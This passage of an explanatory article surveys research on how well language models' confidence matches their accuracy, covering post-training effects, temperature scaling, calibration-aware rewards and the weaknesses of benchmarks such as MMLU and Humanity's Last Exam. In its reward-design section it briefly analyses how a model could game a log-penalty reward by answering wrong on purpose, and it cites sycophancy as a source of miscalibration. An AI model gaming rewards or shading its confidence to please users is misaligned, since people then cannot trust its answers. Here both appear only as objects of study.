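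P(IK) could also reflect how hard a question is in general, rather than what this particular model knows. To separate the two, Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) for two models, A and B, with the same size and design but different training data. They then looked at the trivia questions that only one model answered correctly, 650 for A and 826 for B.

| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
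|---|---|---|
| A's average P(IK) | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| B's average P(IK) | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model gave higher probabilities to the questions that it could answer, so P(IK) contains some model-specific information. But the differences are only 5 to 7 points. Model A gave itself a 41% chance on questions that it got wrong and B got right, much higher than it would have with good self-knowledge. P(IK) therefore seems to measure mostly general difficulty.

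In a second experiment, the researchers trained each of two models, A and B, to predict which questions it could answer and which the other could. B predicted its own results better than A predicted them, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846, but the two models predicted A's results equally well, at 0.863.

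## Why does post-training disturb calibration, and can it be repaired?

The early studies found good calibration mainly in base models, but most people use post-trained assistants. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows reliability diagrams for GPT-4 on a subset of MMLU before and after post-training. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 in the base model to 0.074 in the post-trained model, about ten times as much.

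GPT-4 apparently didn't lose knowledge during post-training. The base and post-trained versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI used to compare them. The higher calibration error therefore probably reflects a change in the model's probabilities rather than in what it could answer.

OpenAI counted all four options of each question, so these figures aren't comparable with those of most later studies, which count only the chosen one. The report gives no details of the training method, so the diagrams can't show which part of post-training worsened calibration. OpenAI left out BIG-bench results after finding that parts of the benchmark had accidentally ended up in GPT-4's training data.

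### What each kind of training rewards

In text prediction, the penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. This log loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, so accurate probabilities minimise it. Reinforcement learning instead rewards each answer, for example with 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model then gets the most reward by always giving the answer most likely to be rewarded.

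Suppose a model can't tell the questions in some group apart, and B is right on 70% of them and C on the other 30%. If the model gives B a probability of *p* and C a probability of 1 − *p*, its average log loss is −0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *p* = 0.7. Its average reward is 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), or 0.3 + 0.4*p*, which is highest at *p* = 1.

| Probability given to B | Average log loss (lower is better) | Average reward (higher is better) |
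|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 99% | 1.39 | 0.70 |

Kadavath and colleagues attributed their own assistant's poor calibration to reinforcement learning, which they wrote tends to collapse a model's predictions towards whatever behaviour earns the most reward. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits the collapse but doesn't remove the incentive.

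Comparisons of the same model at different stages of training mostly support this explanation. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version also trained with the log loss to imitate example answers, and a version that went through direct preference optimisation (DPO) after that imitation training. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and doesn't use a proper scoring rule. Only the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated.

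*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar jump in versions of Llama 3.1 8B. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, ECE was 14.9% after imitation, 25.1% after DPO, and 25.2% after a final stage of reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. But 14.9% is already high, so a proper loss doesn't guarantee good calibration. The loss encourages accurate probabilities on text like the training examples, and the conversations used to train an assistant may not look much like a medical exam.

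Other features of post-training may contribute. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) mentions sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its confidence to agree with the user. It also identifies grading that rewards guessing as a cause, as Kalai and colleagues did.

Some of the apparent damage may come from the chat format rather than the training. Assistants often start a reply with a word like "Sure" or "Certainly", so first-token probabilities can be a poor guide to accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues note that earlier studies had tested assistants only in the chat format, which made it impossible to separate the two causes.

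### Probabilities of exactly 100%

Some assistants give an answer letter a probability of exactly 100%. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) measured how often this happened on MMLU's validation questions, with no solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Accuracy | Answers with a probability of exactly 100% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 74.9% | 45.7% |
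| GPT-4o | 83.6% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 82.0% | 0.0% |

All four models are post-trained, so post-training alone can't explain the difference between them. Zellinger and Thomson suggest that the cause may be techniques that make a model cheaper to run, such as storing its internal numbers less precisely.

GPT-4o mini may have been right on nearly all of the questions where it gave 100% confidence, but a user can't tell from that number which of those answers to check.

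*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) seems at first to contradict OpenAI's result. On practice questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time when it gave its answer a probability of about 96%. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time when it gave its answer a similar probability.

However, the study's calibration chart labels the model only as "GPT-4", which could mean the base model or the assistant. The chart also compares GPT-4 with an older model, so it can't show what post-training did to GPT-4. Even if the researchers tested the assistant, an error of 3 points at one confidence level is compatible with the ECE OpenAI reported, since the errors at other levels may be larger.

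### Temperature scaling

If post-training makes probabilities too extreme, an obvious repair is to make them all less extreme. A model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, one for each option. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended in 2017, divides every logit by the same positive number, the temperature *T*:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the logit of option *i*, and the sum runs over all the options. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a higher one brings them closer together. We can get the same result without the logits by raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling so they add up to 100%.

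Suppose an assistant gives one option 94% and the other three 2% each. With *T* = 2.5, the power is 1/*T* = 0.4. Raising 0.94 to that power gives 0.976, and raising 0.02 to it gives 0.209. The four results add up to 1.603, so the top option's new probability is 0.976 / 1.603, or 61%.

| Temperature | Top option | Each other option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 81% | 6% |
| 2.5 | 61% | 13% |
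| 5 | 42% | 19% |

Dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the model's top answer and its accuracy stay the same.

Temperature scaling can change how different questions rank by the model's confidence, though. Suppose a model gives the options of one question 58%, 40%, 1% and 1%, and those of another 61%, 13%, 13% and 13%. It is more confident in its answer to the second question. At a temperature of 2.5, its top probabilities become 44% and 38%, so it is more confident in its answer to the first. Temperature scaling can therefore slightly change AUROC on a four-option test, but it mainly affects calibration.

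Researchers usually choose the temperature that minimises the log loss on a set of questions with known answers. A single temperature can't correct opposite errors. If a model is overconfident in law and underconfident in biology, raising the temperature will help in law but make the model even more underconfident in biology.

Kadavath and colleagues trained an assistant with human feedback. Its letter probabilities looked badly calibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed them on three different tests. This suggests that post-training had mostly exaggerated the base model's preferences without rearranging them. An earlier study of gender bias similarly found that assistants trained with human feedback scored much like a base model at a lower temperature.

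Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't correct. Adjusting the temperature also has no effect on a probability of exactly 100%, because the other options have zero probability, and zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

Zellinger and Thomson instead used logistic regression, which fits a curve that converts a model's probability into an estimated chance of being right. They first replaced each probability *p* with ln(1 / (1 − *p*)), which spreads out the values near 100%, so that 98%, 99% and 99.9% become 3.9, 4.6 and 6.9. For answers at exactly 100%, they used the highest finite value in the data.

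The curves were fitted on MMLU's 285 development questions and tested on the validation questions. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.7% for GPT-4o mini and 4.8% for GPT-4o. When the curves were fitted to the original probabilities, the errors were 14.8% and 11.2%.

### Using the base model as a guide

Both methods require questions with known answers, which can be expensive to produce in fields such as medicine. Luo and colleagues avoided this by calibrating the assistant against the base model instead of an answer key. They gave both models the same questions and chose the temperature that brought the assistant's letter probabilities closest to the base model's, counting only questions on which the two models chose the same letter.

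Questions on which the models disagree would push the temperature too high and make the assistant underconfident. Suppose the assistant gives B 94% and the other options 2% each, while the base model ranks A highest and gives B only 20%. No temperature can lower the assistant's probability for B to 20%, because even an infinite temperature would leave all four options at 25%.

Copying the base model's confidence on every question would also make the assistant underconfident if the assistant is more accurate. Suppose the two models disagree on 20% of the questions, and the assistant gets 50% of those right while the base model gets 30%. The assistant's overall accuracy is then 4 points higher, so even if the base model is perfectly calibrated, its confidence would be 4 points too low for the assistant on average.

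On MMLU, Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects, using that subject's validation questions. The table shows the average ECE across subjects.

| Assistant | No repair | Base model as guide | Temperature scaling with answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.7% | 8.6% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.4% | 8.4% | 8.7% |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 16.2% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.9% | 7.8% | 8.4% |

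The base model was a slightly better guide than the answer key for three of the four assistants, possibly because an average subject has only about 27 validation questions. The base model gives a probability for all four options, while the answer key gives only the right one, so the base model may produce a steadier estimate from so few questions. Small samples also inflate ECE, so some of the remaining error is probably noise.

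The guide can be a base model other than the assistant's own, which is useful because companies often keep their base models private. Using Google's Gemma 3 12B base model as the guide reduced GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA from 21.2% to 7.0%. The method still needs the assistant's token probabilities, so it doesn't work with services that return only text.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, also found a way to use the disagreements. They compared the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B with its base model on MMLU, layer by layer. Layers are the successive steps in a model's computation, and researchers can estimate which answer the model would give if it stopped at each one. When the two models chose the same answer, they were similar throughout, except that the post-trained model was more confident at the end. When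 they chose different answers, they diverged sharply at a middle layer.

The 2026 method still matches the models' final probabilities, but it also matches how their preference for an answer develops after the split. It gives this second match more weight when the split is sharper. The method still produces a single temperature, so the assistant's answers stay the same. In the paper's main comparison, it lowered ECE from 10.8% to 2.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, while the 2025 method reached 7.8%. For Qwen2.5 14B, it lowered ECE from 16.7% to 2.4%, close to the 2.3% that temperature scaling reached with the answer key.

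### Adding calibration to the reward

Developers can also change what reinforcement learning rewards. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to reason, answer and then state its confidence. They subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward for a right answer:

reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

Here *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81.

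One might worry that a model could avoid the penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. The formula rules this out. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p* − [(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)] = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The best confidence to state is therefore *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p*². With confidence stated this way, a deliberately wrong answer earns an average of 0, a 50% guess earns 0.25, and an answer that is 90% likely to be right earns 0.81. The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

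Not every proper scoring rule would work. With a log penalty in place of the Brier penalty, an honest 50% guess would earn an average of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19. The model would do better on hard questions by deliberately answering wrong with 0% confidence, which would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5 7B base model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so the model would have good reason to be unsure. They tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets.

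| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other tests, accuracy | Other tests, AUROC | Other tests, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the model trained with the ordinary reward had an accuracy of 63%, an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC at chance, the same results it would get if it always claimed to be 100% sure. The Brier penalty almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

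Base models are often well calibrated when confidence is measured by the probabilities they assign to answer letters. Here the base model had to state its confidence as a number, and its ECE was 0.53.

On the other tests, the Brier penalty roughly halved the calibration error compared with the ordinary reward, but the resulting ECE of 0.21 is still large. These tests included GPQA's graduate-level science questions but not MMLU or MMLU-Pro, so the size of the benefit on those two benchmarks is unknown.

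### Training a model to state its confidence

Fine-tuning can also teach a finished assistant to state better numbers, without reinforcement learning. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B. They prepared the training examples as follows:

1. Ask the model each question several times, and record its most common answer and the share of samples that agree with it.
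2. Find out how often the most common answer is right at each level of agreement.
3. Train the model to give its most common answer along with that accuracy as its confidence, plus a little random variation.

For example, if answers that appear in 90% of samples are right only 60% of the time, the model learns to state about 60% confidence in them. After training, it can do this without repeated sampling.

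On new MMLU-Pro questions, GPT-4.1 mini's ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.05, and its AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68. Its accuracy hardly changed across the tests, because the training examples contained its own usual answers, including the wrong ones. Training it to state the raw level of agreement instead gave an ECE of 0.31 and an AUROC of 0.65 on MMLU-Pro. Using the answer key therefore improved calibration much more than discrimination.

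The researchers next trained GPT-4.1 mini on MMLU-Pro, school mathematics and trivia together, then tested it on three unfamiliar datasets.

| Test | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Discrimination improved on all three, but by much less than on MMLU-Pro, and calibration became worse on TruthfulQA. The training also didn't carry over to another way of expressing confidence. After GPT-4.1 mini learned to state its confidence as a number, it was no better at choosing which of two questions it was more likely to get right, and training on that choice didn't improve its numerical confidence. Training on both tasks together gave better results on the unfamiliar datasets, with ECEs of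 0.13 to 0.15.

### What the training teaches

A model could learn to predict its accuracy by learning which kinds of questions it tends to get right, or by learning to report how strongly it favours one answer. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*.

Researchers trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, MedMCQA and a set of arithmetic problems, and the test questions covered different topics from the training questions. The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. Part of this gain may come from a change in how confidence was measured, because the researchers asked the untrained models to state a number but read the trained models' predictions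 from an added output.

They then compared the trained confidence with two quantities. Accuracy on a question was the probability the model gave to the correct option. Consistency measured how concentrated its probabilities were, from 0 if all the options were equally likely to 1 if a single option had all the probability. In the earlier example with 94%, 2%, 2% and 2%, consistency is 0.79 whichever option is right. Accuracy is 0.94 if the top option is right, but 0.02 if another one is.

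On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, the trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy. For Qwen3.5 9B on MedMCQA, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.81, respectively. The model was far too confident on many questions where it consistently chose the same wrong answer, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25%.

In arithmetic, the same model's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Yax and colleagues suspected this was because the arithmetic test questions were much more like the training questions. To check, they tested every model on all the datasets. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, the confidence of the models trained on arithmetic also switched to following consistency. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the less a question resembled the training questions, the more closely the models' confidence followed consistency rather than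 accuracy.

Yax and colleagues explain this by noting that a model has no direct access to the truth. It may have learned a false claim as firmly as a true one, in which case both produce the same internal signal. Training can teach it that it is often wrong about a familiar kind of question, but this doesn't help with unfamiliar kinds.

Consistency is still useful because a capable model that strongly favours one answer is usually right. But on a multiple-choice test, anyone who can see the letter probabilities can calculate consistency without any extra training of the model. On unfamiliar questions, training may therefore mainly turn this existing signal into a more sensible confidence score, and do little to help detect confident mistakes.

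The study covered only small models that were compressed to fit on a single chip and answered without reasoning first. Larger models may have better signals of their own errors, and reasoning may expose a contradiction before a model answers.

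## Are MMLU and BIG-bench still good tests of calibration?

GPT-3 got most MMLU questions wrong in 2020, so researchers had many errors to use in judging its confidence. The best models now get about 95% right, which leaves far fewer errors to use.

If a model always claims to be 100% sure, its expected calibration error (ECE) is one minus its accuracy. Such a model would have an ECE of 0.56 with GPT-3's accuracy of 43.9%, but only 0.08 with an accuracy of 92%. Its ECE falls as it learns more facts, even though its confidence never changes and gives no indication of which answers are wrong. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) warns that ECE mostly reflects accuracy once a model's confidence values have collapsed into a narrow range.

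The Brier score has a similar problem when accuracy is high. At 92% accuracy, a model that always gives 100% confidence scores 0.080, while one that always gives 92% scores 0.074. On a harder test with 50% accuracy, always giving 100% would score 0.50, and always giving 50% would score 0.25.

### Too few errors to measure discrimination

AUROC detects a model whose confidence is always 100%, because such a model scores 0.5, the chance level. But AUROC compares the model's confidence in its right answers with its confidence in its wrong ones, and a very accurate model gives few wrong answers.

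Cacioli's atlas of 33 models divides 1,500 MMLU questions into six subject groups of 250. A model typically made about 20 errors in a group, and in 28 of the 198 combinations of model and group it made fewer than ten. AUROC is imprecise with so few errors. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made nine errors on the 222 humanities questions for which it had results. Its AUROC was 0.65, with a 95% interval from 0.47 to 0.84, so its confidence could have been useless or quite informative. Each error accounts for a ninth of the comparisons between wrong and right answers, so a change in the model's confidence on one wrong answer could move the AUROC by up to 0.11.

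Such intervals can also be too narrow. Gemini 2.5 Pro made seven errors on 171 science questions and had an AUROC of 0.485, with an interval from 0.47 to 0.50. Cacioli computed the intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from the observed answers. If all seven errors had the highest confidence, as seems likely from the figures, no sample could contain an error with lower confidence. The interval would then be narrow because the seven errors didn't vary in confidence, not because the estimate was precise.

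Results that combine more errors are more reliable. When Cacioli split the questions randomly into halves, the models' overall AUROC values in the two halves correlated at 0.87. A single model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses across the six groups was hardly reproducible, with a typical correlation of 0.16 between halves.

Averaged over all 33 models, AUROC was highest for applied and professional subjects such as law and medicine (0.75) and lowest for natural science (0.66) and formal reasoning (0.655). The applied group ranked first in all 500 random resamples of the questions. Cacioli suggests, without testing the idea, that applied questions often depend on a specific fact that a model either has or lacks, while a calculation can go wrong through a series of plausible steps.

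MMLU is still a precise test for weak models. Gemma 3 1B, which was right 39% of the time, had an AUROC of 0.498, and none of its six intervals was wider than about 0.06. We can be confident that its stated numbers are uninformative, but we can't draw as firm a conclusion about Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's numbers in the humanities.

### Better self-knowledge or fewer mistakes

A model's AUROC can rise because it gives lower confidence to its wrong answers, or because it now correctly answers questions it used to get wrong with high confidence. Cacioli separated these causes by looking at questions that an older model got wrong with a confidence of at least 70.

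| | Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5 | Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.71 to 0.80 | 0.57 to 0.77 |
| Confident errors of the older model | 80 | 321 |
| Share that the newer model got right | 35% | 83% |
| Change in confidence where still wrong | −7.9 points | −2.7 points |

Gemma's AUROC rose more than twice as much as Opus's, but mainly because the newer Gemma answered more questions correctly. On 32 questions that only the newer Gemma got wrong, its average confidence was still 91. Opus 4.5 corrected fewer errors but was less confident in its remaining wrong answers. Opus's improvement is more relevant to a user who wants a warning before a mistake.

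A mistake in the scoring program can also look like a property of the model. The first version of the atlas gave OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B an AUROC of 0.53 and described this result as a distinct kind of failure. The program had failed to find a confidence value in 980 of the model's 1,500 replies and had entered 50 for each. Without those replies, the AUROC was 0.80, although the remaining questions are not a random sample.

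Results from one way of asking may not apply to another. Twenty of the models had also taken a different test, in which they were asked after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. Cacioli found no correlation between the models' AUROC on that test and their AUROC on MMLU.

### Wrong keys among the remaining errors

Testing a model on all 14,042 MMLU test questions instead of 1,500 would produce more errors. A model with 95.1% accuracy would get about 690 questions wrong. But by MMLU-Redux's estimate of 6.49%, about 910 of the questions are faulty, which is more than the model would get wrong.

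How many of the 690 errors are due to faulty questions depends on how often the model's answer matches the key on such questions.

| Faulty questions where the model matches the key | Errors from faulty questions | Share of the 690 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 683 | 99% |
| 50% | 456 | 66% |
| 75% | 228 | 33% |

The earlier results for Llama 3.1 405B in Virology imply that it matched the answer key on about 17 of the 57 faulty questions, or 30%. Virology is an extreme case, and many faulty questions in other subjects are merely unclear. So a plausible estimate is that between a third and nearly all of a leading model's remaining errors involve faulty questions.

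The AUROC values also help show how many errors come from faulty questions. AUROC measures how well confidence separates each wrong answer from the right ones, averaged over the wrong answers. If a model is as sure of its answers to faulty questions as of its right answers, the answers marked wrong on faulty questions contribute 0.5 on average, while its real errors contribute at most 1. Opus 4.6 has an AUROC of 0.81, so either at most about 39% of its errors come from faulty questions, or it was less confident on those questions, as it should be when the wording is ambiguous.

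Errors in the answer key make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. A model that answers 99% of questions correctly, with 99% confidence, will look 4 points overconfident if its answers match the key only 95% of the time. This distortion would matter little on a test with 50% accuracy, but when accuracy is this high it may be larger than the model's real calibration error.

### What memorised answers do to confidence

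Memorised answers usually make a model look better calibrated than it is. Suppose a model has memorised 50 of 100 questions and answers them correctly with 100% confidence. On the other 50 it always states 90% confidence but gets only 35 right, or 70%. Its confidence is 20 points too high on the questions it hasn't memorised, but the average gap over all 100 is only 10 points.

| | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
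| All 100 questions | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| The 50 questions it has not memorised | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Judging by the test score, the model seems useful but slightly overconfident. On new questions, its calibration error is twice as high and its confidence is no help in finding errors. The AUROC of 0.79 comes entirely from the difference between questions it has memorised and questions it hasn't.

If a model has memorised a wrong answer in the key, it gets credit for a confident false answer. Contamination can therefore offset part of the calibration error that faulty keys cause, so a low calibration error on MMLU doesn't rule out either problem.

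### Confidence on easy and hard questions

A model's calibration also depends on how difficult the test is. For example, the 11 models that Michael and colleagues tested were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have known of this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. It arises when difficulty changes accuracy more than it changes confidence.

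The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, which limits their ability to choose favourable results afterwards. They tested popular models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on true-or-false questions, science questions, reading passages, law school logic problems and the detection of false answers. One weakness is that they kept only questions to which every model gave a usable reply, which cut the logic problems from 230 to 86.

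They also created LifeEval, a test whose difficulty they could change without changing the subject. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached, such as 80. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the correct probability for each guess, so the test doesn't need to mark individual guesses right or wrong.

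| Margin allowed | Average stated confidence | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The models lowered their confidence on the harder version, but not nearly enough. The five reasoning models were much better calibrated than the six ordinary chat models, with an average ECE of 0.04 compared with 0.15. They may have seen the life tables in training, though this would help with accuracy as well as confidence.

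A model that states about 93% confidence on every test, whatever the difficulty, will look almost perfectly calibrated on MMLU if it gets 93% of the questions right. The same model would be badly overconfident on a test where it gets 50% right. MMLU can't reliably distinguish this model from one that adjusts its confidence to the difficulty, because too few of its questions are now hard for the best models.

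### A small private test with a human tester

ConfidenceBench avoids saturation and contamination with 200 new questions that its first author wrote and kept private. It has 50 questions of each of four kinds:

- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up if someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over;
- calculations in which a small rounding error leads to a plausible wrong answer;
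- exact words from well-known books, such as the fifth word of a particular chapter;
- facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave the questions to 15 models three times. One volunteer also answered them all, with internet access and one minute per question. The last column of this table subtracts each Brier score from the score that the same test-taker would have got by always stating their overall accuracy. It therefore shows how much the individual confidence values helped.

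| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Gain over always stating accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.103 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.079 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.040 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 | −0.120 |

The first three have almost the same Brier score for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more questions correctly, while the human had the most informative confidence. Flash-Lite would have scored much better if it had stated 55% confidence every time.

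The human result comes from one person who could look things up, so it can't serve as a human baseline. With 200 questions, the margin of error on that person's accuracy is about 6 points, so the tiny differences in Brier score among the top scores are not meaningful. Repeating the test three times reduces the random variation in a model's replies but not the effect of the author's choice of questions.

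Some of the results also depend on unusual features of the questions. Several OpenAI and Google models refused to quote words from books for copyright reasons, and these refusals counted as random guesses. On the questions about unknowable facts, the best models stated a confidence of about 25% but were right more often than that, perhaps because some options were more plausible than others. The test shows large differences between models that MMLU accuracy would not reveal, but it is too small and specialised to replace a broad test.

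### Reasoning models on BIG-Bench Hard

BIG-Bench Hard has the same problem as MMLU when the best models score above 90%, although smaller models still make many errors on it. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* uses BIG-Bench Hard, MMLU-Pro and four tests of mathematics, finance, medicine and law. The study covers six open models with 4 to 33 billion parameters, all of which reason in writing before they answer.

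The researchers trained small separate programs to estimate, from a single attempt, whether a finished answer was right. They trained them on 10,000 questions from ten other datasets. Some programs read the reasoning as text, and others used the model's internal numbers from each stage. They then tested the programs on up to 51,951 questions per model.

| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Best at discrimination (reads the whole text) | 0.672 | 0.160 |
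| Best at calibration (also uses the structure of the reasoning) | 0.670 | 0.148 |
| The model's own stated confidence | 0.603 | 0.279 |

Stated confidence had the worst calibration, but even the best of the trained programs had a calibration error of about 15 points. More complicated designs did not reliably do better, so the researchers suspect that the information they used contains little more about correctness. They left out agreement among repeated samples because generating many long answers takes too much computation.

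These are averages over six tests. The models were noticeably better calibrated on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro than on the medical exam questions, where confidence had little relation to accuracy. A good result on a BIG-bench task is therefore weak evidence that the same method will work in medicine. The models were also limited to 4,096 tokens per answer, which is short for a difficult problem. Larger commercial models might give different results.

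BIG-Bench Extra Hard would be a more demanding choice. Gemma 4 31B scores 74.4% on it, which means about 1,160 wrong answers out of 4,520 questions, enough to estimate AUROC fairly precisely.

### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on MMLU, also helped create a much harder successor because the leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced 2,500 questions from experts in dozens of subjects. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest require a short answer. Scale Labs, which publishes the results, asks each model for its confidence and reports the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error.

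The best models had low accuracy and poor calibration when the test came out in January 2025. Amazon's Nova Pro, released the month before, has an accuracy of 4.4% and a calibration error of 80%. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Nova Pro's results with those of newer models, as of May 1, 2026. The last column below shows the calibration error each model would have if it always reported 100% confidence, which is 100% minus its accuracy.

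| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4% | 51% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 56% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 64% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80% | 96% |

Calibration errors have fallen a lot since Nova Pro, but much of the improvement comes from higher accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error is only 3 points lower than it would have been if its stated confidence had been 100% on every question. GPT-5.4 Pro is slightly less accurate, but its error is 18 points lower than it would have been with 100% confidence, so its stated confidence must have been much lower than Gemini's. Gemini 3.1 Pro was still one of the two best models on ConfidenceBench, which is another reason not to infer a model's calibration from one test.

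The way the organisers chose the questions also makes models look overconfident. They first tested each proposed question on leading models and generally kept only those the models got wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 200 wrong. If the organisers kept only those 200, the model would have 80% confidence and zero accuracy on them. Newer models were not used in this selection, but they probably share some of the older models' mistakes, so the effect may remain.

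Humanity's Last Exam also has errors in its answer key. After an investigation in 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The organisers released a refined set of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond, in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 already scores 80.2% on it, so there may soon be few model errors left to study on this test too.

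### From multiple choice to written answers

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no list of options, and the answers run to several sentences. Müller and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence is still reliable in that setting. They collected 685,000 long answers from up to 20 open models on seven tests, including MMLU and GPQA. For multiple-choice questions, they showed the models one option at a time and let them reason at length about whether it was right.

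Of four sources of confidence compared on the same answers, only agreement among ten samples was well calibrated. Stated confidence and P(True) were nearly always high, whether or not the answer was right. Multiplying the confidence values for each word gave almost every long answer a confidence near zero.

This seems to contradict Ding's finding that at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples often agreed on a wrong answer to GPQA questions. Differences in method may explain the discrepancy. Ding measured agreement on one of four options, while Müller and colleagues asked about each option separately, and three out of four options are wrong. Müller and colleagues also use the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins as one of their main summary figures. This correlation would be perfect even if confidence were 20 points too high in every bin, although they also published full calibration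 charts. They accept that agreement fails when a model makes the same mistake repeatedly.

All seven tests use questions with definite answers that a program can check. An essay or a piece of advice may be partly right, so it's not clear what a single confidence value for it should mean.

### Questions with several right answers

An MMLU question should have exactly one right option, so if sampled answers differ, at least one must be wrong. But many ordinary questions have more than one right answer. Suppose someone asks for the name of a painkiller that treats headaches, and 12 of 20 sampled answers are ibuprofen, six are acetaminophen and two are wrong. Although 90% of the samples are right, "acetaminophen" gets a confidence of only 30%, because only six samples match it.

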